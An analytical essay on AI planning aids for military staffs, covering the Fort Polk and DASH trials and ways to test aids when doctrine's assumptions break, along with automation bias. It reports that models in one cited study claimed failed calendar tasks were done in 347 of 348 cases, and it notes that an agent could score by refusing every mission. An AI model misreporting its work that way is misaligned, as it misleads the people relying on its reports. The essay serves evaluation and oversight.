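In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division took AI tools to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, described the tools in a press briefing, transcribed in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026). His staff had trained language models on Army, joint and divisional doctrine, and each staff section had built its own bot. The intelligence section's bot processed more than 25,000 reports from drones in ten days.

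Three officers on that staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, wrote their own account, *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (2026), for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In the case they describe most fully, the lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while other officers added details and software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order in the Army's format. The brigade wrote three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

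According to Bell, battalions at Fort Polk usually receive their defence orders about when the enemy's scouts set out. His battalions received theirs 72 hours earlier, which gave them time to put in every planned obstacle and then add more. The staff also had more time for wargaming and spent a little over four hours on it on average. The defence held, but this can't be credited entirely to the AI tools, because the brigade also brought more than 500 drones and no similar brigade went through the exercise without AI for comparison.

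Drafting suits a language model because the officers have already made the decisions and can check the draft against what they meant. The brigade's drafts needed that check. Lajeunesse and colleagues list wrong unit names, phase lines in the wrong order, control measures that were not in the original order, and movement times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Timing errors of that size can matter in battle, since German tanks at Sedan reached the ridge only minutes before the French.

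Section chiefs found these errors because they refused to trust the drafts, and the list includes only errors that somebody caught. They are ordinary mistakes that an officer with the order and a map can find, and none of them depends on whether the doctrine fits the situation. An accurate draft of a bad plan poses a different problem, because the clean format may make the plan look more finished than it is.

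The brigade's tools also had a good network connection and no classified data to protect. A wartime headquarters can't count on either condition. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on 136 tactical scenarios from wars since 1945 and found that the constraints of real deployment badly weakened the models' tactical decisions. Lajeunesse and colleagues advise staffs to rehearse planning without the tools.

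### Proposing courses of action: the Air Force trials

The strongest case for letting an aid propose plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these trials, software teams build tools over about two weeks, and evaluators compare the tools' results with those of people working by hand.

The task in DASH-2, held in the summer of 2025, was to choose the best weapon for a target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the AI tools took less than ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly twenty problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take an officer 100 hours, so output on that scale is useful only if other software filters it first.

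Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the crews took sixteen minutes to produce three (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*). But he said the software's options weren't all workable, so they needed screening. His example was a tool that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can blind the weapon's sensor.

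This is a small version of the convoy failure. Matching an infrared weapon to a target works only in suitable weather, and the software left that condition out. The airmen knew about the condition, so it was easy to name and add, unlike the one missing from the convoy rule. The department reports that in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent. It doesn't say what the change was, but a gain of that size suggests that one fault caused most of the bad recommendations.

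DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to produce courses of action for problems ranging from a routine airstrike to investigating a strange electronic signal or protecting a disabled navy ship adrift. Henley reports in the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. People took about 19 minutes, while the tools could produce plans in under one minute.

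In DASH-3, AI tools outperformed human planners on problems the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside the crews' normal training. The tools had no experience of these problems either. This result runs against the usual fear that planning aids will do well on familiar problems and badly on strange ones, where experienced people adapt. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* adds that both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data. People felt overwhelmed and forgot parts of it under pressure, but the best tools retained all of it. When a situation is unfamiliar and time is short, remembering the whole briefing may help more than years of experience with other problems.

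That result should lower confidence that people will fix a plan where software fails. But the 49-point gap probably overstates the difference between a good tool and a good staff, for several reasons.

- The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. A staff in the first hour of a crisis couldn't count on that.
- The crews were mostly air specialists, working on problems that involved several services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
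- The 97 percent belongs to the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 percent describes people's plans in general.

Picking the tool with the best score tends to overstate how good it is. In an invented example, if six tools each produced valid plans 80 percent of the time and evaluators judged thirty plans from each, the highest score would average about 89 percent. Luck alone therefore probably doesn't explain a score of 97 percent, but it could account for several points. A buyer can still choose the best tool, but should test it again on new problems before believing the figure.

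An unfamiliar scenario also differs from a novel one, in which a hidden assumption is false. The DASH-3 briefing included the chance that each missile or jammer would defeat a given target. If those numbers were right, a tool could do very well by using them faithfully. Neither Henley's account nor Breaking Defense's suggests that the organisers made any of them wrong for the situation, as tests that break an assumption do. Weather, the weak point of DASH-2, affected DASH-3 only when organisers announced that an airfield had closed or a flight was late. DASH-3 is therefore good evidence that software can cope with unfamiliar facts, but it provides little evidence about how software handles rules that no longer work.

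Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* describes a later trial that combined several tools, and the Air Force held another sprint in July 2026 with a Space Force officer leading the crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports findings on workload from that sprint but no new figures for plan quality.

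### Proposing courses of action: the brigade that refused

The brigade at Fort Polk had trained its models on doctrine and used them every day, but wouldn't let them propose courses of action. Bell said this was because language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". Lajeunesse and colleagues give another reason. They argue that deciding where to concentrate force and what risk to accept is the commander's job, and that a commander can't delegate it to a machine.

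Their argument would hold however good the software became, but Bell's claim is about what models can do, so a test could prove him wrong. The brigade didn't run one, because its lead planner never asked the AI for a course of action. The headline of Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* therefore makes the exercise sound more like an experiment than it was. Bell's view deserves some weight as the judgment of an experienced officer who spent a year studying AI and autonomous weapons.

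Other evidence is mixed. Tools in DASH-3 planned routes across a map, but for a handful of aircraft over an hour rather than a brigade in woods and swamps over days. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, adapted a commercial Palantir tool to propose plans for battalions. The tool produced good plans for some scenarios, but it also misread data, gave inconsistent answers and handled graphics poorly. The Army was still pursuing such tools in July 2026, when it was trying COA-GPT, the aid with five sentences of doctrine in its prompt, at a large exercise in California, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

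Something else Bell told the reporters is a better reason for his caution. He said that "our old doctrine" would not win the next fight, and that the opposing force was so good at finding large formations that his brigade had to split into platoons, squads and teams and come together only to strike. Yet the brigade's bots had learned from doctrine, and if that included older manuals, a bot might well have proposed gathering the battalions first. It could have done so even if it read the terrain perfectly, so better map-reading would not reduce this risk. This is a risk and not a prediction, because the bots had also learned from the division's own procedures, which may have been more up to date.

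### Checking courses of action

The brigade did let AI criticise plans that officers had made. Its executive officer had a tool write pointed questions and took them to the meeting where the staff fitted the plan together. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. Bell told reporters that he had kept AI on the staffs "where we could control it", according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach*.

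Nobody in these trials measured how many real flaws such questions exposed. Weist and Kepley write that AI revealed hidden assumptions in the staff college experiment, but they give no examples. The MA-Bench results give some reason for doubt, since the models tested met only 38 percent of the requirements about decisions that would come up later in the operation.

An aid that misses most problems can still be a useful critic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a staff working alone overlooks half of the false assumptions in its plans, and that an aid would catch a third of all false assumptions. If what the aid catches is independent of what the staff catches, the two together overlook only a third. The staff loses a few minutes to bad questions, but a flaw the aid misses leaves the staff no worse off than it would be without the aid. If the aid writes the plan, a flaw it misses may go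 straight into the order.

The real gain would be smaller if the staff and the aid had learned from the same manual, because they would tend to overlook the same things. Donovan and the students both left out Taiwan. A critic that had recent intelligence and reports from other wars, and wasn't told to follow doctrine, would be more likely to flag the drones. Whatever sources the critic has, the staff shouldn't take its lack of objections as approval, because models fail mostly by leaving things out.

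Ordinary software can do some of the checking, such as checking the range of the glide bombs. If it were given the rule that an infrared weapon needs a clear view, it could check all 6,000 options produced in an hour and remove those that break it.

### Dividing the work

The evidence favours giving an aid tasks whose results an officer can check against a separate source, such as the order, a map or the officer's own words. The evidence for using an aid is weakest where an answer could look correct but miss the one point that matters.

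| Task | Evidence | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | MA-Bench: 58% of stated requirements met, 72% for limits on the operation; mostly omissions | Ask for a long list with a source for each fact; an officer still reads the order |
| Finding legal and ethical rules | ARMOR: about 81% to 95% on multiple-choice questions | Let the aid find the rule; a lawyer decides how it applies |
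| Drafting orders | 101st: three orders in about 23 hours each, with errors in names, lines and timings | Use it once officers have decided; each section checks its own part |
| Inferring what matters | MA-Bench: 33% of inferred requirements met; no human baseline | Keep it with the staff; use the aid's list to add to theirs |
| Proposing short plans from reliable numbers | DASH-2: ignored cloud; DASH-3: best tool 97% valid, people 48% | Let the aid propose options after software has checked the known conditions; an officer chooses |
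| Proposing ground manoeuvre | 101st: refused without a test; Schroder and colleagues: inconsistent results | Officers write the first plans; use the aid only for extra options |
| Checking plans | 101st: useful questions, but no count of flaws found | Use it freely to raise questions, never to clear a plan |

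## Testing the aid on situations its doctrine does not cover

Most published trials tested software in situations where doctrine was a fair guide. A plan that follows the manual usually works there, so testers who count how often the software agrees with the manual also learn something about whether its plans would work. When one of the doctrine's unstated assumptions is false, they learn very little from that count.

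### What a conformity score leaves out

Suppose 95 percent of an aid's plans follow doctrine, and nine in ten of those plans work in ordinary situations. Then the enemy changes weapons, and only one in ten of the plans that follow doctrine works. The aid still scores 95 percent for conformity, because neither the aid nor the manual has changed, but most of its plans now fail. An aid that followed doctrine only 60 percent of the time might do better, if some of its departures happened to suit the new situation.

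Question sets built from manuals can't show whether an aid misapplies doctrine to situations it doesn't cover. Park and colleagues required each question to be answerable from the doctrinal passage it was based on, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also judge briefs against doctrine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* describes a similar gap in medicine, where models do very well on licensing exams but much less well in simulated practice and in advising on real emergency visits.

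A test of household robots comes closer to measuring adequacy. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) checked plans against a simulated kitchen for what they call latent failures, in which the plan keeps running without an error message but no longer achieves its goal. The best of six models wrote error-free plans at most 17 percent of the time. Having the models work through the state each step would leave behind cut latent failures by up to 72 percent. The convoy plan has a latent failure because the trucks can carry out every line of the order until the drones arrive.

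### Four kinds of change

Testers can alter a scenario in several ways that look alike on paper but demand different things of the aid.

| Change | In the supply mission | What a good aid does |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | The ship brings 200 tonnes instead of 240 | Puts the new number into the same method |
| Changed physical or technical limit | Drones can reach the whole column | Sees that the convoy rule no longer protects the trucks and proposes something else |
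| Opponent with different aims | The raiders want to lure the escorts away and attack the port | Plans around what the raiders want |
| Changed meaning of success | Peace talks open tomorrow, and one burnt truck on television would end them | Asks the commander what the mission is now for |

DASH-3 mostly tested new facts, which don't make a rule fail by themselves. The other three kinds of change can each make a hidden assumption false, and all three have happened in war. The Sagger missile changed a technical limit, Sadat wanted less than Israeli intelligence assumed, and success in Vietnam meant something different from what American bombing doctrine assumed.

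### SAIL-ON

DARPA worked on this problem from 2019 to 2023 in a programme called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). It did so, according to its *SAIL-ON* page, because AI had mastered games with rigid rules but coped badly with the changing conditions that troops face. *NovPhy* (2023), a test from the programme, explains that SAIL-ON defined novelty as a situation that violates an "implicit or explicit" assumption in an agent's model of the world. With a planning aid, the false assumption may be in the doctrine manual rather than in the aid's own model.

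Ten teams built agents and six others tested them, in settings that included Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) stress the strict separation between the two groups in *Introduction to open-world AI*, an overview co-written by the programme's DARPA lead. If an agent's designers also chose the surprises, they would know in advance what the agent was going to face.

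The programme sorted novelties into eight types. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) applies them to a simulated air strike in which an AI-controlled fighter must destroy an ammunition store guarded by two missile launchers.

| Type | Example in the air strike |
|---|---|
| Objects | A town where nobody may fire appears near the target |
| Agents | The launchers' missiles gain range |
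| Actions | A launcher becomes mobile |
| Relations | A sensor stops sending data |
| Interactions | A sensor sends false data |
| Rules (later "environment") | Every order to fire takes effect after a delay |
| Goals | A launcher's crew stops guarding the store and hunts the fighter |
| Events | An enemy fighter arrives halfway through |

When the missiles' range grew, the agent didn't detect the change and kept sending aircraft to their destruction. Chadwick and colleagues proposed ranges of 50, 55 and 60 kilometres as easy, medium and hard versions. They gave 1 point for destroying the target, 0 for failure and half a point for an abort that lost nothing. The half point makes sense because a warning that no safe plan exists is useful. But an agent could earn half marks by refusing every mission, so a tester also has to count how often it refuses when nothing is wrong.

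The eight types leave out the last kind of change in the supply mission, a change in what counts as success. The "Goals" type covers only what others want, and Chadwick and colleagues say that changing the agent's own goal would defeat the purpose of the experiment. That is reasonable for research, but it leaves military buyers with few published examples to follow when writing such scenarios.

In a typical SAIL-ON trial, an agent played a long series of games, and at some unannounced point the evaluators changed something and left it changed. They recorded how often the agent detected the change after it happened, how many games that took, and how often it raised an alarm before there was anything to detect. They also measured its reaction:

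*reaction = agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline's performance before it*

The baseline was a good agent with no means of handling novelty. The reaction score divides the tested agent's win rate after the change by the baseline's win rate before it. If the baseline won 75 percent of its games before the change and the tested agent wins 60 percent afterwards, the score is 60 ÷ 75 = 0.80. Another measure divides the tested agent's performance by the sum of both agents' performance, all measured after the change. If the baseline has dropped to 40 percent, this gives 60 ÷ (60 + 40) = 0.60. A score of 0.50 would mean that the tested agent had no advantage over the baseline.

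Detecting a change and coping with it were loosely related. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly agent that won 76 percent of its games under the normal rules. Under one hard change, its detection score was 48 percent and it won only 29 percent of its games. Under another, its detection score was 32 percent but it won 82 percent. Some changes don't hurt the agent's strategy, and a few help it. Holder and colleagues also report that being able to describe the novelty did little to help agents adapt. These agents are old, and their results don't carry over to language models, but the firewall and the practice of scoring detection, reaction and false alarms separately do.

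### Language models and altered rules

The published method most similar to a test for planning aids comes from software work. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI, a pipeline that alters tasks a model has already completed at a computer's command line. It lists the conditions the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, and makes one of them false without announcing the change. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution now fails and another one works.

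Across seven models, average success on one set of tasks fell from 84 percent on the ordinary versions to 53 percent on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary versions (94.5 versus 92.7 percent) but much lower on the altered ones (61.9 versus 74.7 percent). A buyer who looked only at the ordinary scores would have picked GPT-5.4-mini, the less adaptable model.

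The models sometimes missed the change, and sometimes recognised it but did not revise their approach. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised it in about 80 percent of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its approach in 77.5 percent of runs and Grok-4.20 in 47 percent. When Singh and colleagues described the change in the instructions, the models recovered an average of 72 percent of the success they had lost. GPT-5.5's result probably overstates its ability, because AGNI used that model to build the pairs and kept only tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once.

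A command line usually prints an error when something goes wrong, but a planning aid gets no such message before the convoy reaches the gorge. In that respect, an experiment by Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, is a better guide. They had models book events in a calendar program, then renamed the field for participants from "attendees" to "guests" without telling the models. The program still accepted requests that used the old name, but it stored the event with no participants. The models could find the current documentation with one search.

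Models that had used the earlier version did worse than models with no experience. When the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, models succeeded 63 percent of the time with no experience, 100 percent with up-to-date experience and 23 percent with out-of-date experience. When they failed despite complete documentation, they told the user that the task was done in 347 of 348 cases. Announcing the update barely helped, while checking the stored result afterwards helped more but took more than twice as many model calls.

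Testers should give the aid the memory it will have in service, including saved notes and standing rules like those the Brazilian aid collects from its users, because a new copy may pass a test that the same aid would fail after six months of use.

Models may also fail to use information they could easily get. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave four models planning problems of 2 to 30 actions. The models failed most of them, usually by choosing an action whose preconditions weren't met. They passed up chances to inspect the situation first, and they rarely recognised an impossible problem, although they had been told that some were impossible.

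Tests on science problems with altered laws suggest that a model can have trouble coming up with an alternative to a broken assumption even when it can easily check one it is given. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) changed exponents and other parts of known laws and asked nine models to work out the relation from four observations. The models recovered the exact formula of classic laws in 18 to 67 percent of attempts, depending on the model, but never recovered the exact formula of an altered law. An exact match is a strict standard, and the altered laws may simply be more complicated. But when given both the original and altered formulas, GPT-5.5 chose the right one in 95 percent of attempts, whichever law was true.

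The best evidence on the other side is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come with no instructions, rules or stated goals. When the test launched in March 2026, people scored 100 percent and the leading AI models 0.26 percent, according to ARC Prize (2026), which runs it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that the two models sometimes mistook a new game for one they knew. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent through a minimal interface and 99.9 percent through one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96 percent of levels.

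The two scores show that a language model can now learn unfamiliar rules. They also show why a force should test the whole aid, including its memory and interface, and not just the model. But Astra learned by making moves and seeing what happened, and nobody had given it a wrong rulebook. A staff using a planning aid gets only one attempt, and its manual was right last year but may be wrong now.

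### Building a matched pair

A matched-pair test gives the aid two versions of a scenario that are the same except that one assumption holds in the first and fails in the second. A test team could test the convoy rule as follows.

1. Pick a row from the assumption table, here that the enemy can strike only from close to the road.
2. Write the ordinary version, in which the assumption holds and the doctrinal plan works. A paragraph in the intelligence summary reports that the raiders have bought several dozen handheld radios.
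3. Write the altered version by changing that paragraph to several dozen drones that carry explosives. Everything else stays the same, including the length of the packet.
4. Leave the sign where a real staff would find it, without a warning label. If the packet contains no sign at all, the test measures luck.
5. Ask experienced planners who haven't seen the aid's answers to write down what an adequate plan must achieve in each version. They should confirm that the single convoy fails against the drones and that some plan within the task force's means would work.
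6. Run the two versions in separate sessions with the same settings, so that the aid can't compare them. Keep both from its developers.
7. Have planners judge each plan against the list from step 5 without knowing whether the aid or a human staff wrote it.

Planners should judge the plan, not the reasons the aid gives for it. In one part of *SciGame*, GPT-5.6 Terra earned an average of 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations but found the exact law in 1.4 percent of attempts.

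Two extra versions take little work to add and make failures easier to interpret. In the first, the order states explicitly that drones can reach the whole column but offers no advice. An aid that fails the altered version but passes this one has trouble noticing the change, while an aid that fails both has trouble planning for it. The second version is a decoy, with a detail that looks alarming but changes nothing, such as a missile with a range of 51 kilometres where the database lists 50.

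The team then records three scores. The aid *notices* if it mentions the sign and connects it to the plan. It *changes the plan* if it drops the part of the doctrinal plan that the broken assumption undermines. It raises a *false alarm* if it reports a broken assumption in an ordinary or decoy version. Without the last score, an aid could do well by reporting a broken assumption every time.

### Reading the result

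Suppose a team runs 40 pairs. The aid produces 36 adequate plans in the ordinary versions and 22 in the altered ones.

| | Altered plan adequate | Altered plan inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan adequate | 21 | 15 | 36 |
| Ordinary plan inadequate | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Adequacy falls 35 points, from 90 percent to 55 percent. Of the 40 pairs, 15 got worse and one got better, a net decline of 14 pairs, or 35 percent.

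Could luck explain the drop? In 24 pairs the aid succeeded twice or failed twice, and these say nothing about a difference between the versions. That leaves 16. If breaking the assumption made no difference, each of the 16 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. Sixteen tosses can come out in 65,536 ways, of which 17 contain at least fifteen heads. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 34 ÷ 65,536, or about one chance in 1,900. This is the sign test. For the same kind of paired result, *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), a study in an unrelated field, uses an approximation called McNemar's test:

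*(|15 − 1| − 1)² ÷ (15 + 1) = 169 ÷ 16 ≈ 10.6*

Anything above 3.84 would happen by luck less than one time in twenty. With so few pairs, the exact count is the better choice.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval of 19 to 51 points. With smaller numbers, the team might learn almost nothing. If five pairs had got worse and one better, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026), which sets out a protocol for paired tests of AI evaluators, recommends fixing the analysis before anyone sees the results and calling such an outcome "inconclusive". An inconclusive result doesn't mean the aid performs equally well on both versions.

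The sign test also can't rule out that the altered scenarios were harder for some other reason, so it helps to give both versions to a human staff. If the staff's plans also score 35 points lower on the altered versions, the aid may be no worse than people at handling broken assumptions, but that wouldn't show it is safe.

The other scores suggest what to repair. Here is one way the 40 altered plans might divide.

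| In the altered version | Plans | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed and changed the plan | 21 | 19 |
| Noticed but kept the plan | 10 | 0 |
| Didn't notice but had a different plan anyway | 3 | 3 |
| Didn't notice and kept the plan | 6 | 0 |

In ten of the 18 failures, the aid mentioned the drones but still sent the convoy. A looser instruction about when to follow doctrine might prevent those failures, but better search of the intelligence reports would not.

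Suppose the aid also raised false alarms in 6 of the 40 ordinary versions, or 15 percent. Broken assumptions are presumably rarer in service than in the test, where half the scenarios contain one. If 50 of every 1,000 missions had one, the aid would correctly flag about 39 of them and raise about 140 false alarms in the rest, so only about one alarm in five would be real.

### What a clean record allows

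A vendor may report that its aid has never failed, having produced an adequate plan in each of 60 independent trials. If the aid's true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.049. An aid that fails roughly one time in twenty would therefore have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 60 trials, so the record can't exclude a failure rate that high. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 trials in a row without a failure.

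Trials are often not fully independent. If the 60 trials were twelve scenarios run five times each, and the aid gave much the same plan on every run of a scenario, the record is closer to twelve trials, and the limit rises to about 22 percent. Similarly, forty matched pairs that all break the convoy rule provide little evidence about any other rule.

The limit also holds only for situations like those in the sample. Results from sixty supply missions against riflemen put no limit on the failure rate against drones. An enemy also won't pick situations at random. Holder and colleagues cite Go programs, against which researchers found a line of attack based on encircling stones. They expect opponents to use AI to look for such weaknesses. An aid that fails in 5 percent of sampled situations could fail far more often against an enemy who has learned which situations make it fail.

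### Automatic detection of unfamiliar inputs

Developers sometimes offer, as a shortcut, a detector that warns when the aid receives input unlike its training data. Researchers call such input out-of-distribution. One common type of detector converts each input into a list of numbers and measures its distance from the training examples. Another measures the model's confidence in its answer and treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

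Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither distance from the training data nor model confidence matches what users want to know. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so it represented the two in nearly the same way. A detector based on distance scored 0.537. Given one dog and one picture of a familiar kind, it would rank the dog as less familiar 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Confidence is no better as a signal in such cases, since a model can have high confidence in a wrong answer and low confidence about an ordinary picture. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve the problem.

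Their experiments used images, but the supply mission has the same structure. The packet contains a port, trucks, raiders and a gorge, all of which appear in hundreds of training documents, so changing one paragraph would probably change the detector's score very little. A relief mission in deep snow, with place names absent from the training documents, might trigger the detector even though every assumption behind the convoy rule holds. The detector measures only how unfamiliar the input is, not whether the rule's assumptions are true. It is still useful for catching corrupted data or reports in the wrong format.

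*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* recommends validators for checking conditions that a staff has already written down. These programs block any action whose preconditions don't hold. A validator that compares the range of the enemy's weapons with the distance the escorts can cover would stop the single convoy, however familiar the scene looked.

### Can anyone test for the unforeseen?

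Validators and matched pairs work only for assumptions that somebody has already thought of, and an officer could fairly object that the worst surprises are the ones nobody thought of. Holder and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they describe true open-world tasks as "those we have not yet considered".

But in many cases someone had foreseen the surprise or already met it. Two years before the Germans marched to the Meuse, Prételat had worked out how long it would take them, and American troops had faced the Sagger a year before Adan's crews did. Officers who play the enemy in exercises and observers of other people's wars can supply assumptions that the aid's developers would miss. With SAIL-ON's firewall in place, the test then measures how well the aid performs under changes its developers didn't prepare for, which is part of what the objector wants to know.

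A force can make the test stricter by withholding an entire category of change from development. Developers might improve the aid on scenarios with new weapons, while testers reserve every scenario in which the enemy has an unexpected goal. If the aid performed much worse on the reserved scenarios, that would suggest it had learned about the new weapons without learning to check whether a rule fits the situation.

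Singh and colleagues tested how far such learning carries over by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a mixture of ordinary and altered tasks. Its success rate on new altered tasks from the same source rose from 11 percent with ordinary training alone to nearly 28 percent with the mixture. On altered tasks from another source, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.1 percent. So a model can learn something general about adapting, but in this experiment most of the gain was on tasks similar to the training material.

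Once developers have read about a scenario, it also no longer tests how the aid handles surprise. The testers should retire each pair once they share the results, and write new pairs as reports come in from the field. Holder and colleagues note that hiding the scenarios makes it hard for outside reviewers to verify the results. Releasing the retired pairs would let reviewers check the work without revealing the scenarios in the next test.

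## Keeping the staff able to reject the aid's plan

An aid that does well on matched pairs will still produce some plans that fail, and no panel of planners grades its plans in operational use. Someone on the staff has to reject the flawed plans, and how often the staff do so matters as much as the quality of the aid.

Suppose an aid's plan is unsound in 10 percent of cases. A staff that catches 80 percent of the unsound plans will accept an unsound plan in 2 percent of all cases (0.10 × 0.20), while a staff that catches only 40 percent will accept one in 6 percent. If the second staff gets a better aid, whose plans are unsound in only 5 percent of cases, it will still accept an unsound plan in 3 percent of cases, which is more than the first staff does with the worse aid.

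The catch rate also depends on what is wrong with the plans. Suppose six plans in every hundred contain a visible error, such as a bridge that doesn't exist, and four follow doctrine but rest on a false assumption. If the staff catches all six of the first kind and two of the second, it catches 80 percent of the bad plans and misses two. If the developers then fix every visible error, the staff still misses two bad plans, but its catch rate falls to 50 percent. Officers who hardly ever see the aid make a mistake may also check less carefully and catch only one of the four. Three bad plans would then get through, one more than before the aid improved.

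### Why a doctrinal plan is hard to reject

Anchoring and automation bias both lower the catch rate. Anchoring is the influence of the first number or idea people encounter on their later judgments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Each can occur without the other. A staff can anchor on a colonel's first sketch without using a computer, and an officer can defer to software even when she consults it last. An aid that produces a plan in the first minutes of mission analysis makes both more likely.

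If the aid invents a bridge, an officer can prove the error by pointing at the map. It is harder for her to object to a single convoy because of the raiders' drones. The staff won't find the problem by checking the plan against the manual, as they usually do, and her colleagues trained on the same manual and expected a single convoy anyway. She has to argue from one paragraph in the intelligence summary that an approved rule doesn't apply tonight, then propose an alternative without a rule to cite for it. If the staff follows her advice and loses trucks, she will also find that harder to explain than losing them while following the manual.

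That is an argument rather than a measured result. The nearest experimental evidence comes from people judging plans that merely looked reasonable. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, and an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5, now long out of date. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and participants said whether they trusted it to produce the right result. Three of the plans were sound and three had a flaw. When the assistant started from a sound plan, people's trust was well placed in 75 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the task and on how much control they had. When it started from a flawed plan, their trust was well placed in only 3 to 27 percent.

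Some of the flaws did little harm. The imperfect credit card plan still gave the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it wasn't foolish. The currency exchange plan is a better test of misplaced trust. It put two transactions into one step and the software carried out only one of them, so the unedited plan failed every time. Among people who couldn't edit that plan, only 11 to 20 percent distrusted it.

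Other participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps. They got the currency exchange right 10 to 13 percent of the time, a small improvement over zero. They also lowered the average quality of the sound plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. An "edit" button, or a commander's right to change the plan, doesn't help people see what needs changing.

### When the suggestion comes first

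At the US Army War College on 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, the language-model system from the Taiwan exercise. Because of what they had seen in earlier trials, the organisers had discouraged the team from using it at the start of the game. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, which was still early in the game. Its plan looked valid but did not account for resource limits.

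About thirty minutes into play, the team noticed this, but one member said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf, who describe the game, write that the team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

This is one anecdote. Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how a team without Donovan handled the same problem, and officers also overlook shortages when they plan without software. The case was easier than the convoy, because the players had already found the flaw and anyone can count supplies. The anecdote is still useful because it bears on the standard advice to think before asking the machine. This team had a period without the machine, and that doesn't seem to have protected them.

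In controlled studies, the order in which people see information affects their estimates. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which nearly 290 people made estimates after seeing an anchor number either before or after the background information. On average, those who saw the anchor first moved 51 percent of the way from the anchor to the true value, and those who saw it last moved 68 percent. If the anchor were 10 hours and the true value 20, their guesses would be about 15 and 17 hours. The reported effect size of 0.52 standard deviations doesn't match the reported averages and spreads, which imply nearly 0.8, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

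The best evidence on planning, which is very different from estimating a number, is thirty years old and comes from *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994). In that study, 30 professional airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 commercial flying hours, worked through four cases in which an aircraft already in the air met bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning aid. With the simplest version, pilots drew their own routes on a map and the computer worked out fuel and time. With the second, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer to find a route. The most automated version had all these functions and displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

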